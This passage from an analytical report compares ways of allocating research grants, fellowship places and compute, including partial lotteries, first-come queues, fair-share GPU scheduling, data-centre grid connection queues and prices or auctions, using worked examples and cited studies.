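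Their own method, MERIT, is for funders who doubt the model. It requires only an interval for each proposal, such as the range from its lowest to its highest review, and assumes nothing about which values within the interval are more likely. If two proposals with overlapping intervals compete for one grant, a funder who picks one may pick the worse. Tossing a coin guarantees a 50% chance of funding the better one, whichever it is. MERIT extends this idea to thousands of proposals. It sets the odds to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals funded under the least favourable ordering the intervals allow.

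MERIT also never funds a proposal while rejecting another whose interval lies entirely above the funded proposal's interval. In a simple lottery among proposals that clear a quality bar, an outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed.

### A lottery with gradual odds

Applicants' chances change abruptly at the edge of a quality bar or tie group, so a lottery meant to make small score differences matter less can make some of them matter a great deal. In a draw from MATS's top 20%, the last person above the bar has a 29% chance and the next person has none. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested MERIT and the Swiss method on reviews from two AI conferences and the SNSF, and found that changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

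Their alternative, the *Clipped Linear Lottery*, raises the odds gradually:

1. Average each applicant's reviews to get a score *u* between 0 and 1.
2. Choose a slope *w*. A steeper slope makes the result closer to strict ranking.
3. Compute *wu* + *b* for everyone, counting anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Choose the number *b* so that the results add up to the number of places.
4. Use the results as each applicant's chance, and draw exactly as many winners as there are places.

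Suppose four people apply for two places and the slope is 2. Setting *b* to −0.6 makes their chances add up to two.

| Score | 2 × score − 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0% |

If the third applicant's score rises from 0.4 to 0.5, *b* falls to −0.7. The third applicant's chance rises to 30%, the second's falls to 70%, and nobody else's changes.

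The lottery guarantees stability. If each score is the average of *r* reviews, changing one review by δ changes applicants' chances by at most 2*w*δ/*r* in total. The lottery also guarantees that, with *k* places for *n* applicants, the winners' total score falls short of the best possible total by at most *k*(1 − *k*/*n*)/(4*w*) on average. In the example, the limit on this shortfall is 0.125 and the actual shortfall is 0.06. At MATS's selection rate, if the slope is at least about 0.5, no rule with an equally strong stability guarantee could lower this limit by more than about 6%.

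These guarantees concern review scores, not the value of the work. If a programme's scores have zero validity, the Clipped Linear Lottery chooses no better than a full lottery but still costs as much as any other review.

### Effort wasted in competition

The break-even calculation for ranking treated the cost of an application, *c*, as fixed. But applicants work harder when more is at stake, and much of this effort may only help them beat each other. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) modeled this problem in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*.

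In the model, a researcher has a project of scientific value *v* and decides how strong a proposal, *x*, to write. Winning brings the researcher *v* plus a private reward *v*₀, such as prestige or promotion. If η(*x*) is the chance that a proposal of strength *x* wins, the researcher chooses *x* to maximise

(*v*₀ + *v*)η(*x*) − *c*(*v*, *x*).

Here *c* is the research given up to write the proposal, minus any improvement the writing made to the project. Stronger proposals have a higher *c*, but for a proposal of a given strength, *c* is lower for someone with a better project. This is why reviewers can learn anything about quality from proposals.

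Suppose reviewers judge proposals perfectly. To win, a researcher must write a proposal too strong for anyone with a less valuable project to bother matching. The researcher who only just wins therefore puts in effort worth as much to them as the grant. Researchers with better projects write equally strong proposals with less effort. The table shows the results for Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative numbers, in which project values run from 0.25 to 1, low values are more common, and *v*₀ is zero.

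| Rule | Average value per award | Research lost per award | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, 45% win | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Competition, 15% win | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Competition, 5.7% win | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Lottery for 5.7%, 45% qualify | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |

With a selection rate of 5.7%, the competition funds better projects than the lottery does, but its net gain is less than half the lottery's. In the lottery, a qualifier has only about a one-in-eight chance of an award, so each researcher puts in about an eighth of the effort they would in a competition that funds 45%. There are eight qualifiers for every award, so the effort lost per award is the same as in that competition. Gross and Bergstrom prove that, in general, a lottery's efficiency depends on the share of applicants who qualify, not on the number of awards.

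The conclusion depends heavily on the pool of projects staying the same. With these numbers, the best rule would be to hand out money at random without asking for proposals, which gives a net gain of 0.50. But if a real funder did this, people with no project would soon ask for money too.

Some evidence suggests that competition determines how hard applicants work. When Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of its application form in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals. Gross and Bergstrom call this an anecdote, and they knew of no study comparing the efficiency of competitions and partial lotteries.

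Some of the effort spent on a proposal may also be useful. Myers (2022), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, analysed survey answers from 2,640 American professors who expected to spend an average of seven hours a week raising funds. Among professors expecting similar funding, those who planned to spend more time on fundraising didn't expect to do significantly less research. One explanation is that writing a proposal improves the project and makes people want to work on it. But the answers are forecasts, and only about 3% of invited professors completed the survey. Newcomers applying for fellowships may learn something from writing a research plan, but probably not from taking a third coding test.

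### More applicants

A lottery can also attract people who would not have entered a competition. Adda and Ottaviani, in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation*, show that weaker candidates are more willing to apply when reviewers make more mistakes, because they have a better chance of winning by luck. In their test on applications to the European Research Council, when a field's evaluation errors rose by one standard deviation, applications rose by 0.4 standard deviations. They studied noisy reviewers, not lotteries, but a lottery should have a similar effect because it also weakens the link between merit and success.

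For a programme like MATS, this could use up the time a lottery saves. At a validity of 0.3, drawing at random from the top 20% loses 0.18σ per place compared with selecting in strict rank order. If *c* is 0.02σ, applications take time worth 0.35σ per place, so the lottery must halve the time per application to break even. If it also attracts 70% more applicants, it must cut that time by almost three-quarters. If *c* is only 0.005σ, applications take time worth less than 0.09σ per place, so saving time can't make up for the lottery's loss.

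### Trials by research funders

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first of the funders now using partial lotteries. In 2013 it began drawing lots among proposals that met its standard for Explorer Grants, which support research that could transform a field. The Volkswagen Foundation notes that the lottery decided only three to eleven grants a year. That is too few to show whether the winners' research was better or worse. The foundation's *Partially Randomized Procedure* describes a similar scheme in Germany.

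The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, introduced its draw in 2017 in "Experiment!", a programme for risky ideas. A jury chose some projects, and the foundation drew others at random from the remaining suitable and eligible applications. Two outside evaluators interviewed grantees and compared awards before and after the change. According to the foundation, they concluded that the method can make grantees more diverse and reduce the risk of bias. The interviews are weaker evidence than the comparison of awards, because people who have just won a lottery are likely to think well of it.

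The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger trial since 2022 with grants of up to £10,000. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, which about 60% pass, and a draw then selects the winners from those that pass. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%, from around 600 to more than 1,100 in the latest round. This supports the prediction that lotteries attract more applicants, but the trial had no control group, and other changes in British academia may have contributed.

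The trial also changed who won, mostly by changing who applied. Researchers of Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders. Even if their success rate relative to other applicants had not changed, their share of awards would have risen to about 16%. Everyone in the draw has the same chance of winning, so any remaining gap between their share of applicants and their share of awards comes from the quality check or from luck.

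Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports larger changes, with non-white researchers rising from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners. Their larger share of applicants would account for only about half of the increase in awards. The two sources group researchers differently, so it is hard to say how much the draw contributed. The British Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because the grants last up to two years and three years was too short to judge the research they produced.

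### Drawing lots before review

A funder saves more time by drawing lots before anyone writes a full application. By the earlier arithmetic, with *c* at 0.02σ and a validity of 0.3, MATS would do best to draw about 970 names and rank only those. This nets 0.33σ per place if entering the draw takes no effort. Ranking everyone and then drawing from the top 20% nets only 0.07σ, unless applicants put less effort into applying.

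A German foundation that funds university teaching holds a lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes its 2024 round. The foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest, drew 500 at random, and invited those applicants to write full proposals. Of the 461 who did, reviewers chose 152. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in people's time, compared with €13.1 million if everyone who seemed likely to submit a full proposal had done so. The larger figure comes from a simulation based on applicants' own guesses about whether they would have gone ahead.

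Applicants and their collaborators spent an average of 10.7 hours on an entry form of 1,500 characters, about the length of a long paragraph. If the people who answered the survey were typical, the short forms took about 65,000 hours in total, roughly twice as many as the full proposals. A fellowship that wanted to save time this way would do better to ask for only a name and proof of eligibility.

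Women received 38% of awards in 2022 and about 47% in the two lottery rounds that followed. However, the foundation had accepted applications in order of arrival in 2022, so the increase may reflect the drawbacks of that rule more than the benefits of a lottery. The differences are only just statistically significant.

### Dutch medical schools

Dutch medical schools provide the best evidence on how people chosen by lottery turn out. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non‐grades‐based selection for medical school* explains that from 2000 the schools could select some students themselves, while a national lottery filled the other places. The lottery gave better odds to applicants with higher school grades. At first, schools could select at most half of their students, but that share grew until the Netherlands abolished the lottery from the 2017–18 academic year.

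For more than fifteen years, selected students and lottery winners took the same courses. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* finds comparisons of the two groups inconclusive. In some studies, selected students got higher grades, dropped out less often and behaved more professionally, but many studies found no significant difference. The differences seemed to shrink over the years.

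Results varied even within one school. *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students in the pre-clinical stage* found that students chosen for qualities other than academic ability did no better than lottery winners in the years before clinical training. Earlier research there found that students chosen by a procedure with an added academic step dropped out less often than lottery winners and got higher grades in their hospital placements.

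Selection could also work by showing who is willing to go through it. In some studies, people who had taken part in selection did better than those who had only entered the lottery. *Selection into medicine* describes how Maastricht's medical school could separate this effect from the effect of the school's choices. Between 2011 and 2013, the school filled 50% to 60% of its places by selection, and some applicants it had rejected then got in through the lottery. Researchers could follow both groups, which avoids much of the range restriction that makes MATS's data hard to interpret.

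*Effects of medical school selection on student motivation* concludes that selection brings only small gains over a lottery and suggests that this may be because nearly all Dutch medical students do well. In the selection formula, σ is small, so even a valid ranking can add little over a lottery. Research careers probably differ much more in value than medical students' grades do, so a fellowship has more to lose from a lottery than a Dutch medical school did.

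### Arguments for and against chance

The usual case for a lottery is that people with equal claims should have equal chances. Supporters add that strict ranking is already partly a lottery, because the outcome near the cut-off depends on which reviewers an applicant happens to get. Reviewers may also consistently favour well-known universities, so that the same people lose every time. A draw prevents that among the applicants who reach it. However, when Luebber and colleagues asked applicants to the German fund which process was fairer, only 35% chose the lottery, although 84% preferred it for the amount of work involved.

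A lottery should also help unconventional work, though by less than its supporters tend to suggest. If reviewers mark down unusual proposals by half a standard deviation, strict ranking at MATS's selection rate gives an unusual applicant about 33% of the chance of an equally good conventional one. Drawing at random from the top 20% raises this to 45%, and from the top 50% to 62%. To protect unusual work well, a funder has to set a low bar, which also lets in a lot of ordinary work. The British Academy's chief executive told Times Higher Education that its lottery had funded more ideas that go against the stream, but he gave no figures.

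Critics object that nobody is accountable for a random choice. A panel can explain why it rejected someone, but a presentation summarised by DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions judge research, lists the lack of feedback as a weakness of pure lotteries. A lottery above a quality bar partly avoids this, since reviewers can still explain why an application failed to qualify. Bad luck can also be easier to accept than a panel's rejection. The British Academy's chief executive says unsuccessful applicants liked being able to tell their universities that they had passed the quality test. If universities start to treat a grant as weaker proof of merit, the private reward for winning falls, and under Gross and Bergstrom's model applicants will waste less effort.

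A lottery's most serious drawback is the risk of losing an exceptional applicant, since a few people may account for much of a field's progress. Drawing fellows at random from the top 20% cuts the best applicant's chance of a place from 28% to 17%. If the programme accepts the top 44 outright and draws the other 82 fellows from the next 397, the chance is 23%, and the programme keeps 84% of the gain from ranking. This is a good compromise if reviewers can recognise exceptional people, but otherwise the reserved places will go to applicants who are merely good at impressing reviewers.

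Lotteries also reward people for entering more than once. Extra entries, some of them speculative, caused trouble in the American lotteries for H-1B work visas and radio licences. A funder can limit each person to one entry per round but can't easily stop people from reapplying in later rounds. If everyone who lost a draw from MATS's top 20% tried once more in the next round, the pool would settle at about 814 people. Each person's chance per draw would fall from 29% to 15%, so their chance over two attempts would still be 29%, but reviewers would have nearly twice as many qualified applications to read. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, who proposed a partial lottery for biomedical grants, suggest in *Research Funding* that good proposals that miss out should stay eligible for later draws, which would avoid most of the extra work.

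### Computing time and safety places

None of the lotteries in Goldberg and colleagues' 2025 list allocates computing time or AI safety research places. The list covers mostly large research funders, so a smaller programme may have run such a lottery without appearing on it.

A lottery suits compute best when projects need all of what they ask for. If a centre can then supply only 31% of demand, scaling down every award would waste the compute. The centre could instead pick 31% of requests by lot, grant them in full, and get about 31% of what full supply would produce. When a project's first hours of compute are worth more than its last, scaling down every award is better than a lottery for full awards.

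Established research groups have more to lose from a lottery. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* notes that gaps in funding may hurt large groups disproportionately. A group that lost a draw for computing time halfway through a long training run could lose months of work. A centre could avoid this by drawing lots only for new projects and guaranteeing each winner enough time to finish.

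## First-come rules and queues

A provider that serves people in the order they apply needs neither reviewers nor a random draw. It can also close applications once its places run out, which saves everyone else the trouble of applying. But it still ranks applicants by how early they apply.

### What order of arrival measures

People may apply early because they have prepared for months or want the place more than others do. They may also be early because a friend told them the opening date, they happened to be free that afternoon, or they used a script to watch the web page and submit a ready-made form. Preparation and keenness are probably related to the value of the work, but contacts, free time and scripts have little to do with it. Speed is also a weaker sign of preparation now that applicants can use AI to write proposals.

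The selection formula also applies to first-come rules, with earliness as the score. In the MATS example, if earliness has a validity of 0.1, a first-come rule gains 0.2σ per place over a lottery. If the validity is zero, it does as well as a lottery, except that applicants can improve their odds by hurrying. If the validity is −0.1, it does 0.2σ per place worse than a lottery.

The validity of arrival order could easily be negative. Suppose a quarter of applicants have demanding jobs, and their work would be worth 0.6σ more than the pool's average, so the other three-quarters average 0.2σ below it. If the places run out before the busy quarter apply, the programme does 0.2σ per place worse than a lottery. Women may be among those who lose out under first-come rules, since their share of the German teaching fund's awards rose after it replaced order of arrival with a lottery.

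The strongest argument for first-come is that it takes little assessment effort. If assessing each applicant takes effort equivalent to 0.02σ, ranking all 2,203 MATS applicants takes 0.35σ per place, while a programme that closes after 126 acceptable applications takes little more than 0.02σ. After subtracting that effort, first-come with a validity of 0.15 would gain about 0.28σ per place, slightly more than the 0.25σ from ranking with a validity of 0.3. This calculation leaves out the effort people put into applying early.

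### Rationing by waiting

*A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel, 1974) gives the standard economic account of queueing. When a provider gives away something valuable, people queue for it, and the wait lengthens until enough of them decide it isn't worth their time. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* (Alderman, 1987) estimates a model of this kind, in which waiting time brings demand into line with supply much as a flexible price would. Unlike money paid to a seller, however, time spent waiting benefits nobody.

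Suppose a centre gives two blocks of GPU time to whoever queues first, and four researchers want one each.

| Researcher | Value of a block | Value of an hour of their time | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | $1,000 | $100 | 10 hours |
| David | $900 | $60 | 15 hours |
| Emma | $600 | $20 | 30 hours |
| Farid | $500 | $25 | 20 hours |

Emma and Farid get the blocks by waiting just over 15 hours, when David gives up. Their research is worth $1,100, but the time they spend waiting is worth $675, which leaves a net value of $425. If the centre instead charged a little over $600 a block, Carla and David would buy them. Their research is worth $1,900, and the centre would have about $1,200 to spend on more machines. A lottery would produce research worth $1,500 on average, with no waiting.

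Emma and Farid win under the queue because their time is worth less than the others'. If everyone's time were worth $50 an hour, Carla and David would win, but each would have to wait 12 hours before Emma gave up. That would use up $1,200 worth of their time, as much as they would have paid under the price, and leave a net value of $700. So even when the right people win, a queue can do much worse than a lottery.

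People don't have to stand in an online queue, so they compete to get in earlier. They write applications before the call opens, watch for announcements and improve their scripts. If everyone becomes faster by the same amount, the same people win and their extra effort is wasted. Less effort is wasted when the prize is small or few people want it.

### Races, rolling admission and standing queues

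First-come rules take three forms. In a *race*, all the places go soon after applications open, so who gets one depends almost entirely on speed. Under *rolling admission*, the provider judges each application as it arrives and accepts those above a bar until the places run out. In a *standing queue*, the provider turns nobody away, but people wait for their turn.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which gives researchers and companies access to European supercomputers, uses rolling admission for small requests. Its *AI Factories Access Calls* describes a "Playground" mode that can give start-ups, smaller companies and beginners access within two working days. Playground has no cut-off dates, and staff check only that applicants are eligible and the project is technically feasible. EuroHPC JU also awards Benchmark and Development access in order of arrival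 because of the number of proposals. Benchmark users can test their code for up to three months before they apply for a larger allocation.

First-come is sensible for awards like these if most applicants can get one. At a selection rate of 90%, selection intensity is only about 0.2, so even reviewers with a validity of 0.3 would add just 0.06σ per award. First-come is harder to justify for EuroHPC JU's awards for AI science and collaborative EU projects. These awards last six months, and experts review every proposal after a cut-off date, but awards then follow the order of arrival. If more proposals pass review than the machines can serve, some adequate projects submitted early will win awards ahead of excellent ones submitted later.

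When demand exceeds capacity, a standing queue favours the most patient applicants. If a centre receives 100 equal-sized requests a month and can serve 31, the queue grows by 69 a month until people start giving up. In the long run, 69 of every 100 applicants leave without being served. This isn't always bad, because someone like Ada, who has another offer and would gain little from the award, may leave first. But someone whose research question will soon be out of date also has good reason to leave.

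### How computing queues choose the next job

Large computing centres rarely run jobs strictly in order of arrival. Many use *fair-share scheduling*, in which a group's priority falls as its recent use rises. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Allocations and compute scheduling* explains that the Alliance's scheduler compares each group's recent use with its target share, which is larger for groups with an award. Past use counts for half as much after each fixed period, called a *half-life*. A group that exceeds its share can keep running jobs on idle machines, but its later jobs may have to wait.

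The scheduler counts what a job stops others from using. If a cluster has 4 gigabytes of memory per processor core, a job that reserves one core and 8 gigabytes counts as using two cores, because it leaves no memory for other jobs to use with the second core.

Schedulers also use *backfilling*, which lets a small job run in a gap as long as it doesn't delay the job at the front of the queue. Suppose a cluster has eight GPUs, and a running job will occupy five of them for another four hours. Three groups with equal target shares have submitted jobs in this order.

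| Job | Needs | Group's recent use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 GPUs for 6 hours | 400 GPU-hours, a week ago |
| B | 3 GPUs for 8 hours | 50 GPU-hours, today |
| C | 2 GPUs for 3 hours | 300 GPU-hours, today |

Under a strict first-come rule, nothing starts until A can run at hour 4, so three GPUs sit idle. Backfilling lets C start immediately because it will finish before A starts. B would still be running at hour 4, so it has to wait.

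If use has a half-life of one week, A's 400 GPU-hours now count as 200. Fair-share scheduling therefore puts B first, A second and C third. B starts at once, and A has to wait until B finishes at hour 8. Backfilling then fits C into the gap between hours 4 and 7.

| Rule | A starts | B starts | C starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict first-come | Hour 4 | Hour 10 | Hour 10 |
| First-come with backfilling | Hour 4 | Hour 10 | Hour 0 |
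| Fair-share with backfilling | Hour 8 | Hour 0 | Hour 4 |

A group's recent use is a poor guide to the value of its next job. Fair-share scheduling also depends on the target shares, so the queue will reflect good judgement if good reviewers set them. It discourages groups from racing to submit jobs, since a group that floods the queue on Monday loses priority by Tuesday. Backfilling gives people a reason to estimate running times carefully, because a job can miss a gap it would have fit if the estimate is too long, and the scheduler can stop it before it finishes if the estimate is too short.

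Canadian groups without an award from the yearly competition run their jobs at the lowest priority, but the Digital Research Alliance of Canada reports that many still use at least as much compute as the competition's minimum request. It advises these groups to keep jobs in the queue, accept longer waits and submit short jobs that need few processors. Active groups without an award also equally split the shares of idle award-holders, according to SHARCNET (2025).

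Queued access favours projects that researchers can easily split into small jobs. A team testing a hundred small models can do well, while one that needs dozens of GPUs at once for a week may wait a long time. Safety researchers face a similar bias on the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Approved users have no cap on GPU-hours, but the scheduler gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs and stops any job after 48 hours. Staff can approve longer runs or raise a job's priority, so researchers with large experiments depend on the staff's judgement.

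### Rolling applications for safety places

Anthropic, an AI company, takes applications for its safety research fellowship on a rolling basis. Applications for the January cohort are due by October 18. Fellows work with a mentor for four months and get about $15,000 a month for compute. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

A programme that decides on applications as they arrive must choose between accepting a good applicant now and saving the place for a better one who may apply later. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem. Suppose there is one place and three applicants, whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The programme must accept or reject each applicant before seeing the next.

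The solution works backwards from the third applicant. If the place is still open when they arrive, the programme takes them, and their expected score is 0.5. It should therefore accept the second applicant only if they score above 0.5. This rule gives an expected score of 0.625 from the last two applicants, so the programme should accept the first only if they score above 0.625.

| Applicant | Score needed | Chance of getting the place |
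|---|---|---|
| First | 0.625 | 37.5% |
| Second | 0.5 | 31.25% |
| Third | 0 | 31.25% |

Under rolling admission, the successful applicant's score averages 0.695, compared with 0.75 if the programme waited to see all three applicants and 0.5 in a lottery. Rolling admission keeps 78% of ranking's gain over a lottery. The unfairness may matter more than the loss. Someone who scores 0.6 is rejected if they apply first but admitted if they apply third and the place is still open.

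A large programme can come closer to full ranking by using earlier rounds to set its bar. If 5.7% of MATS's 2,203 applicants cleared a fixed bar, the programme would usually admit 126 people, give or take about 11. But if 30% more people applied than expected, the places would run out after 77% of them had been assessed, and the last 660 or so would have no chance.

In return, applicants get a quick answer. MATS applicants wait two to three months, and some of the best may accept other offers in that time. Anthropic can avoid most of the stopping problem by leaving most of its decisions until the cut-off, but its answers are then slower. Regular cohorts also help, because someone who applies too late for January can try for the next cohort.

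### Electricity queues for data centres

Requests can surge when a place in line is cheap to hold and potentially very valuable, as has happened in the queues to connect AI data centres to electricity grids. Over five years, Alberta's grid operator, AESO, received 22 large connection requests totalling 1.2 gigawatts (GW) and assessed each one independently. It then received 44 requests totalling 17 GW in 16 months, according to its *Large Load Integration Phase I* (2025). By comparison, the province's peak demand in January 2024 was 12.4 GW.

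Developers have good reason to join such a queue even if they will probably never build. Suppose a connection would be worth $50 million to a developer, but the project has only a 5% chance of going ahead. A place in the queue is then worth $2.5 million, so it makes sense to pay $200,000 for one, and perhaps to file similar requests elsewhere.

In Texas, requests to connect large loads to the grid reached about 474 GW in 2026, some 90% of them from data centres. Experts told Utility Dive that a substantial portion may be speculative or duplicates. Transmission companies there studied each large project separately until ERCOT, the state's grid operator, moved to group studies. According to ERCOT's rule change, *Batch Zero Process for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), the separate studies led to repeated restudies and a growing backlog. Speculative requests therefore delay serious ones even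 if their developers never build anything.

The Alberta Electric System Operator (AESO) limited new demand on its grid to 1,200 megawatts (MW), the amount it calculated it could connect safely by 2028. It started with 16,700 MW of firm supply and subtracted 2,000 for expected outages, 750 for reserves and 12,750 for peak demand. Only projects of at least 75 MW that had reached the study stage could compete for this capacity. Developers also needed a letter of support from the local authority, evidence that the grid could serve them without reinforcement, and financial security of about $14 million per 100 MW.

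AESO planned to divide the 1,200 MW among qualifying developers in proportion to their requests, and to reassign the share of anyone who missed a deadline. It called the deadlines firm but later moved the date for signing contracts from August to October, partly to give developers time to assess a proposed provincial levy on data centres (AESO, 2025). Two projects received all the capacity, 970 MW for one and 230 MW for the other (AESO, *Large Load Projects*). The other developers had to wait for a second phase.

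The test identified projects that were ready to sign contracts, but it didn't measure how valuable they were. A well-financed developer with a mediocre use for the power could pass, while a smaller firm with a better use might not be able to afford the financial security.

American regulators are moving in a similar direction. In an order to PJM, which runs the largest US grid, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) found that PJM's rules were not clear enough to "deter speculative or duplicative requests", according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*. On June 18, 2026, FERC told all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large users or change them within 60 days. Its suggestions included deposits or project milestones, and 60- to 90-day studies, according to RMI, an energy research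 organisation. In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a single one-year review, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

### Remedies for races and speculative requests

*Batching* treats everyone who applies within a fixed window as having applied at the same time. A script that submits in the first second then has no advantage over a person who applies later in the same window. The provider still has to choose among the applicants, by review or a random draw, and applicants wait longer. With monthly windows, the average added wait is about two weeks if applications arrive evenly.

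Applicants can still race to qualify before a batch closes. Texas regulators have approved a first batch, Batch Zero, which sorts projects by how far their studies and commitments have progressed. Projects left out may wait years for their full power. E&E News' *Texas advances major grid rules for data centers* describes a scramble to get in. When ERCOT, the state's grid operator, proposed March 4 as one of the cut-off dates, companies asked it to use dates as late as July 10. A fellowship would have less of this problem, because applicants don't need years of permits and engineering studies, and the next batch may be only months away.

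*Deposits* discourage people who are unlikely to go ahead. If a project is worth *V* and its developer loses a deposit *D* by withdrawing, a project with a probability *q* of going ahead should stay in the queue only if

*qV* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or *q* > *D*/(*V* + *D*).

With *V* at $50 million and *D* at $5 million, the break-even probability is about 9%, so the developer with a 5% chance should drop out. When a project withdraws, Texas has proposed keeping 80% of the security left after costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Regulators expected to finish the rule by December 2026.

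Cash deposits would work badly for researchers, since any deposit large enough to matter to a rich laboratory would exclude students. A computing centre could instead require a short test run of the code, or lower a group's priority in the next round if it abandons an award without good reason. A fellowship could ask for a firm answer within a week of an offer.

*Use-it-or-lose-it* rules give unused resources to other people. They work best when they do this continuously, which avoids the last-minute rush that expiring credits cause. For example, a Canadian group that runs nothing this month has no balance to use up, because others have already used its share. It gets higher priority when it returns, but this advantage fades.

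*Limits per applicant* stop one person from filling the queue under several names. CAIS lets each project leader add up to four collaborators without staff approval. In Canada, a professor and their students share a default account, so a large group can't get a bigger share by having each student queue separately. But a limit at one programme doesn't stop people from applying to others as well. Fellowships could reduce the delays this causes by agreeing on a common date for accepting offers, so that someone with three offers gives up two while people on the waiting lists are still available.

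## Prices, auctions and compute credits

A provider can also charge for compute, using willingness to pay as the proxy. It sets a price at which demand matches supply, or runs an auction to find that price, and gives the compute to whoever pays. Unlike hours spent in a queue, the money can buy more machines.

### What a bid measures

A price allocates compute to its most valuable use if bidders know how valuable their use would be, receive that value themselves, and can afford to bid it. A company that rents GPUs to improve a product roughly meets these conditions. Safety researchers may know more about their own projects than any reviewer does, but most of the benefit goes to other people. If a researcher finds a way to detect deceptive AI models, every AI company and its customers may gain, while the researcher gets a paper and perhaps a better job. Few researchers have much money of their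 own to bid, and they can't borrow it from a bank on the strength of a paper.

Suppose a bid equals the value of the work multiplied by the bidder's budget. The logarithm of the bid is then the logarithm of the value plus the logarithm of the budget. If value and budget are independent, and the logarithm of the budget has *k* times the standard deviation of the logarithm of value, the bid's correlation with value on the log scale is

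ρ = 1/√(1 + *k*²).

In the table, a project one standard deviation above the median is worth twice as much as the median project. The last column is for a centre that can meet 31% of requests, and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of value.

| Budgets vary, compared with value | Budget one standard deviation above the median | Validity of bids | Gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much | 2 times the median | 0.71 | 0.81σ |
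| Twice as much | 4 times | 0.45 | 0.51σ |
| Three times as much | 8 times | 0.32 | 0.36σ |

Even with very unequal budgets, bids do about as well here as reviewers with a validity of 0.3, and nobody has to read a proposal. But the validity of bids here is their correlation with value to the bidder. If value to the bidder correlates at only 0.5 with value to the world, and budgets are unrelated to either, the three validities for bids fall to 0.35, 0.22 and 0.16.

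Budgets may correlate with value. Suppose budgets vary twice as much as value. The validity of bids is then 0.45 if the two are uncorrelated, 0.76 if they correlate at 0.5 because good projects tend to attract grants, and zero if they correlate at −0.5. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) reports that researchers dislike losing computing time to colleagues who can pay more, but points out that research grants may already have this effect.

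### Prices compared with equal rations

The usual alternative to a price is to give everyone the same amount. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, worked out when each method comes closer to meeting people's needs. He measured need by how much someone buys compared with other people on the same income. His ideal allocation gives everyone the average amount, adjusted up or down for their need.

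Equal rations ignore need, so their average squared error is the variance of need, *N*. Under a price, people buy according to need, but those with more money also buy more. Let *T* be the variance of everyone's purchases at the market price. Since *T* combines the effects of need and income, the price's average squared error is *T* − *N*. The price does better if

*N* > *T* − *N*, or *N* > *T*/2.

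A price does better than equal rations if differences in need account for more than half of the variance in compute purchases. Suppose the standard deviation of purchases among groups with equal funding is 20 units, so the variance due to need, *N*, is 400. If the standard deviation across all groups is 25 units, the total variance, *T*, is 625 and a price does better. If it is 30 units, *T* is 900 and equal rations do better. A centre could estimate both variances from records of what researchers rent commercially.

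Weitzman assumes a fixed supply, needs that are independent of income, and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. He leaves out who receives the revenue, which he warns may matter more than anything in the model. He compares pricing only with equal rations, so a centre with good expert reviewers might do better than either. His model also bears on shortages, because it shows that if the market price rises and nothing else changes, differences in income matter more and rationing becomes more effective relative to pricing.

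### Lotteries with resale

Dividing a block of compute equally makes little sense if it is useful only in one piece. *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim, 2012) compares three ways of assigning such a good to people who may not be able to pay what it is worth to them. The provider can sell it at the market price, assign it at random at a lower price and ban resale, or assign it at random and allow resale.

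Suppose a centre has one block for every four applicants. Each applicant's budget and the value they place on a block are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The market price is then $500, since half the applicants value a block at more than that and half of those can afford it.

| Rule | Average value of a block to its final user |
|---|---|
| Free lottery, no resale | $500 |
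| Sale at the market price | $750 |
| Free lottery with resale | $783 |
| Perfect knowledge of values | $875 |

The lottery with resale does better because some poor applicants with valuable projects win and keep blocks they could not have bought. Poor winners with less valuable projects sell to people who can use the blocks better. The resale price settles at about $566. Che and colleagues prove that the ranking of the first three rules holds generally in their model, and that some increases in inequality make the market perform worse and the lottery with resale perform better.

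The lead over the market is only $33 in this example, and it depends on each person entering once. Outsiders with no project will also enter if they can sell what they win. If there are as many of them as real applicants, the lead falls to about $16. Che and colleagues find that, when budgets are tight enough, the best scheme in a simplified version of their model taxes resale and pays people with little use for the good to stay out. A provider that can observe wealth can do better by serving the poorest first and letting them sell, according to *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable* (Kim and Lee, 2023).

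### When a lottery beats an auction

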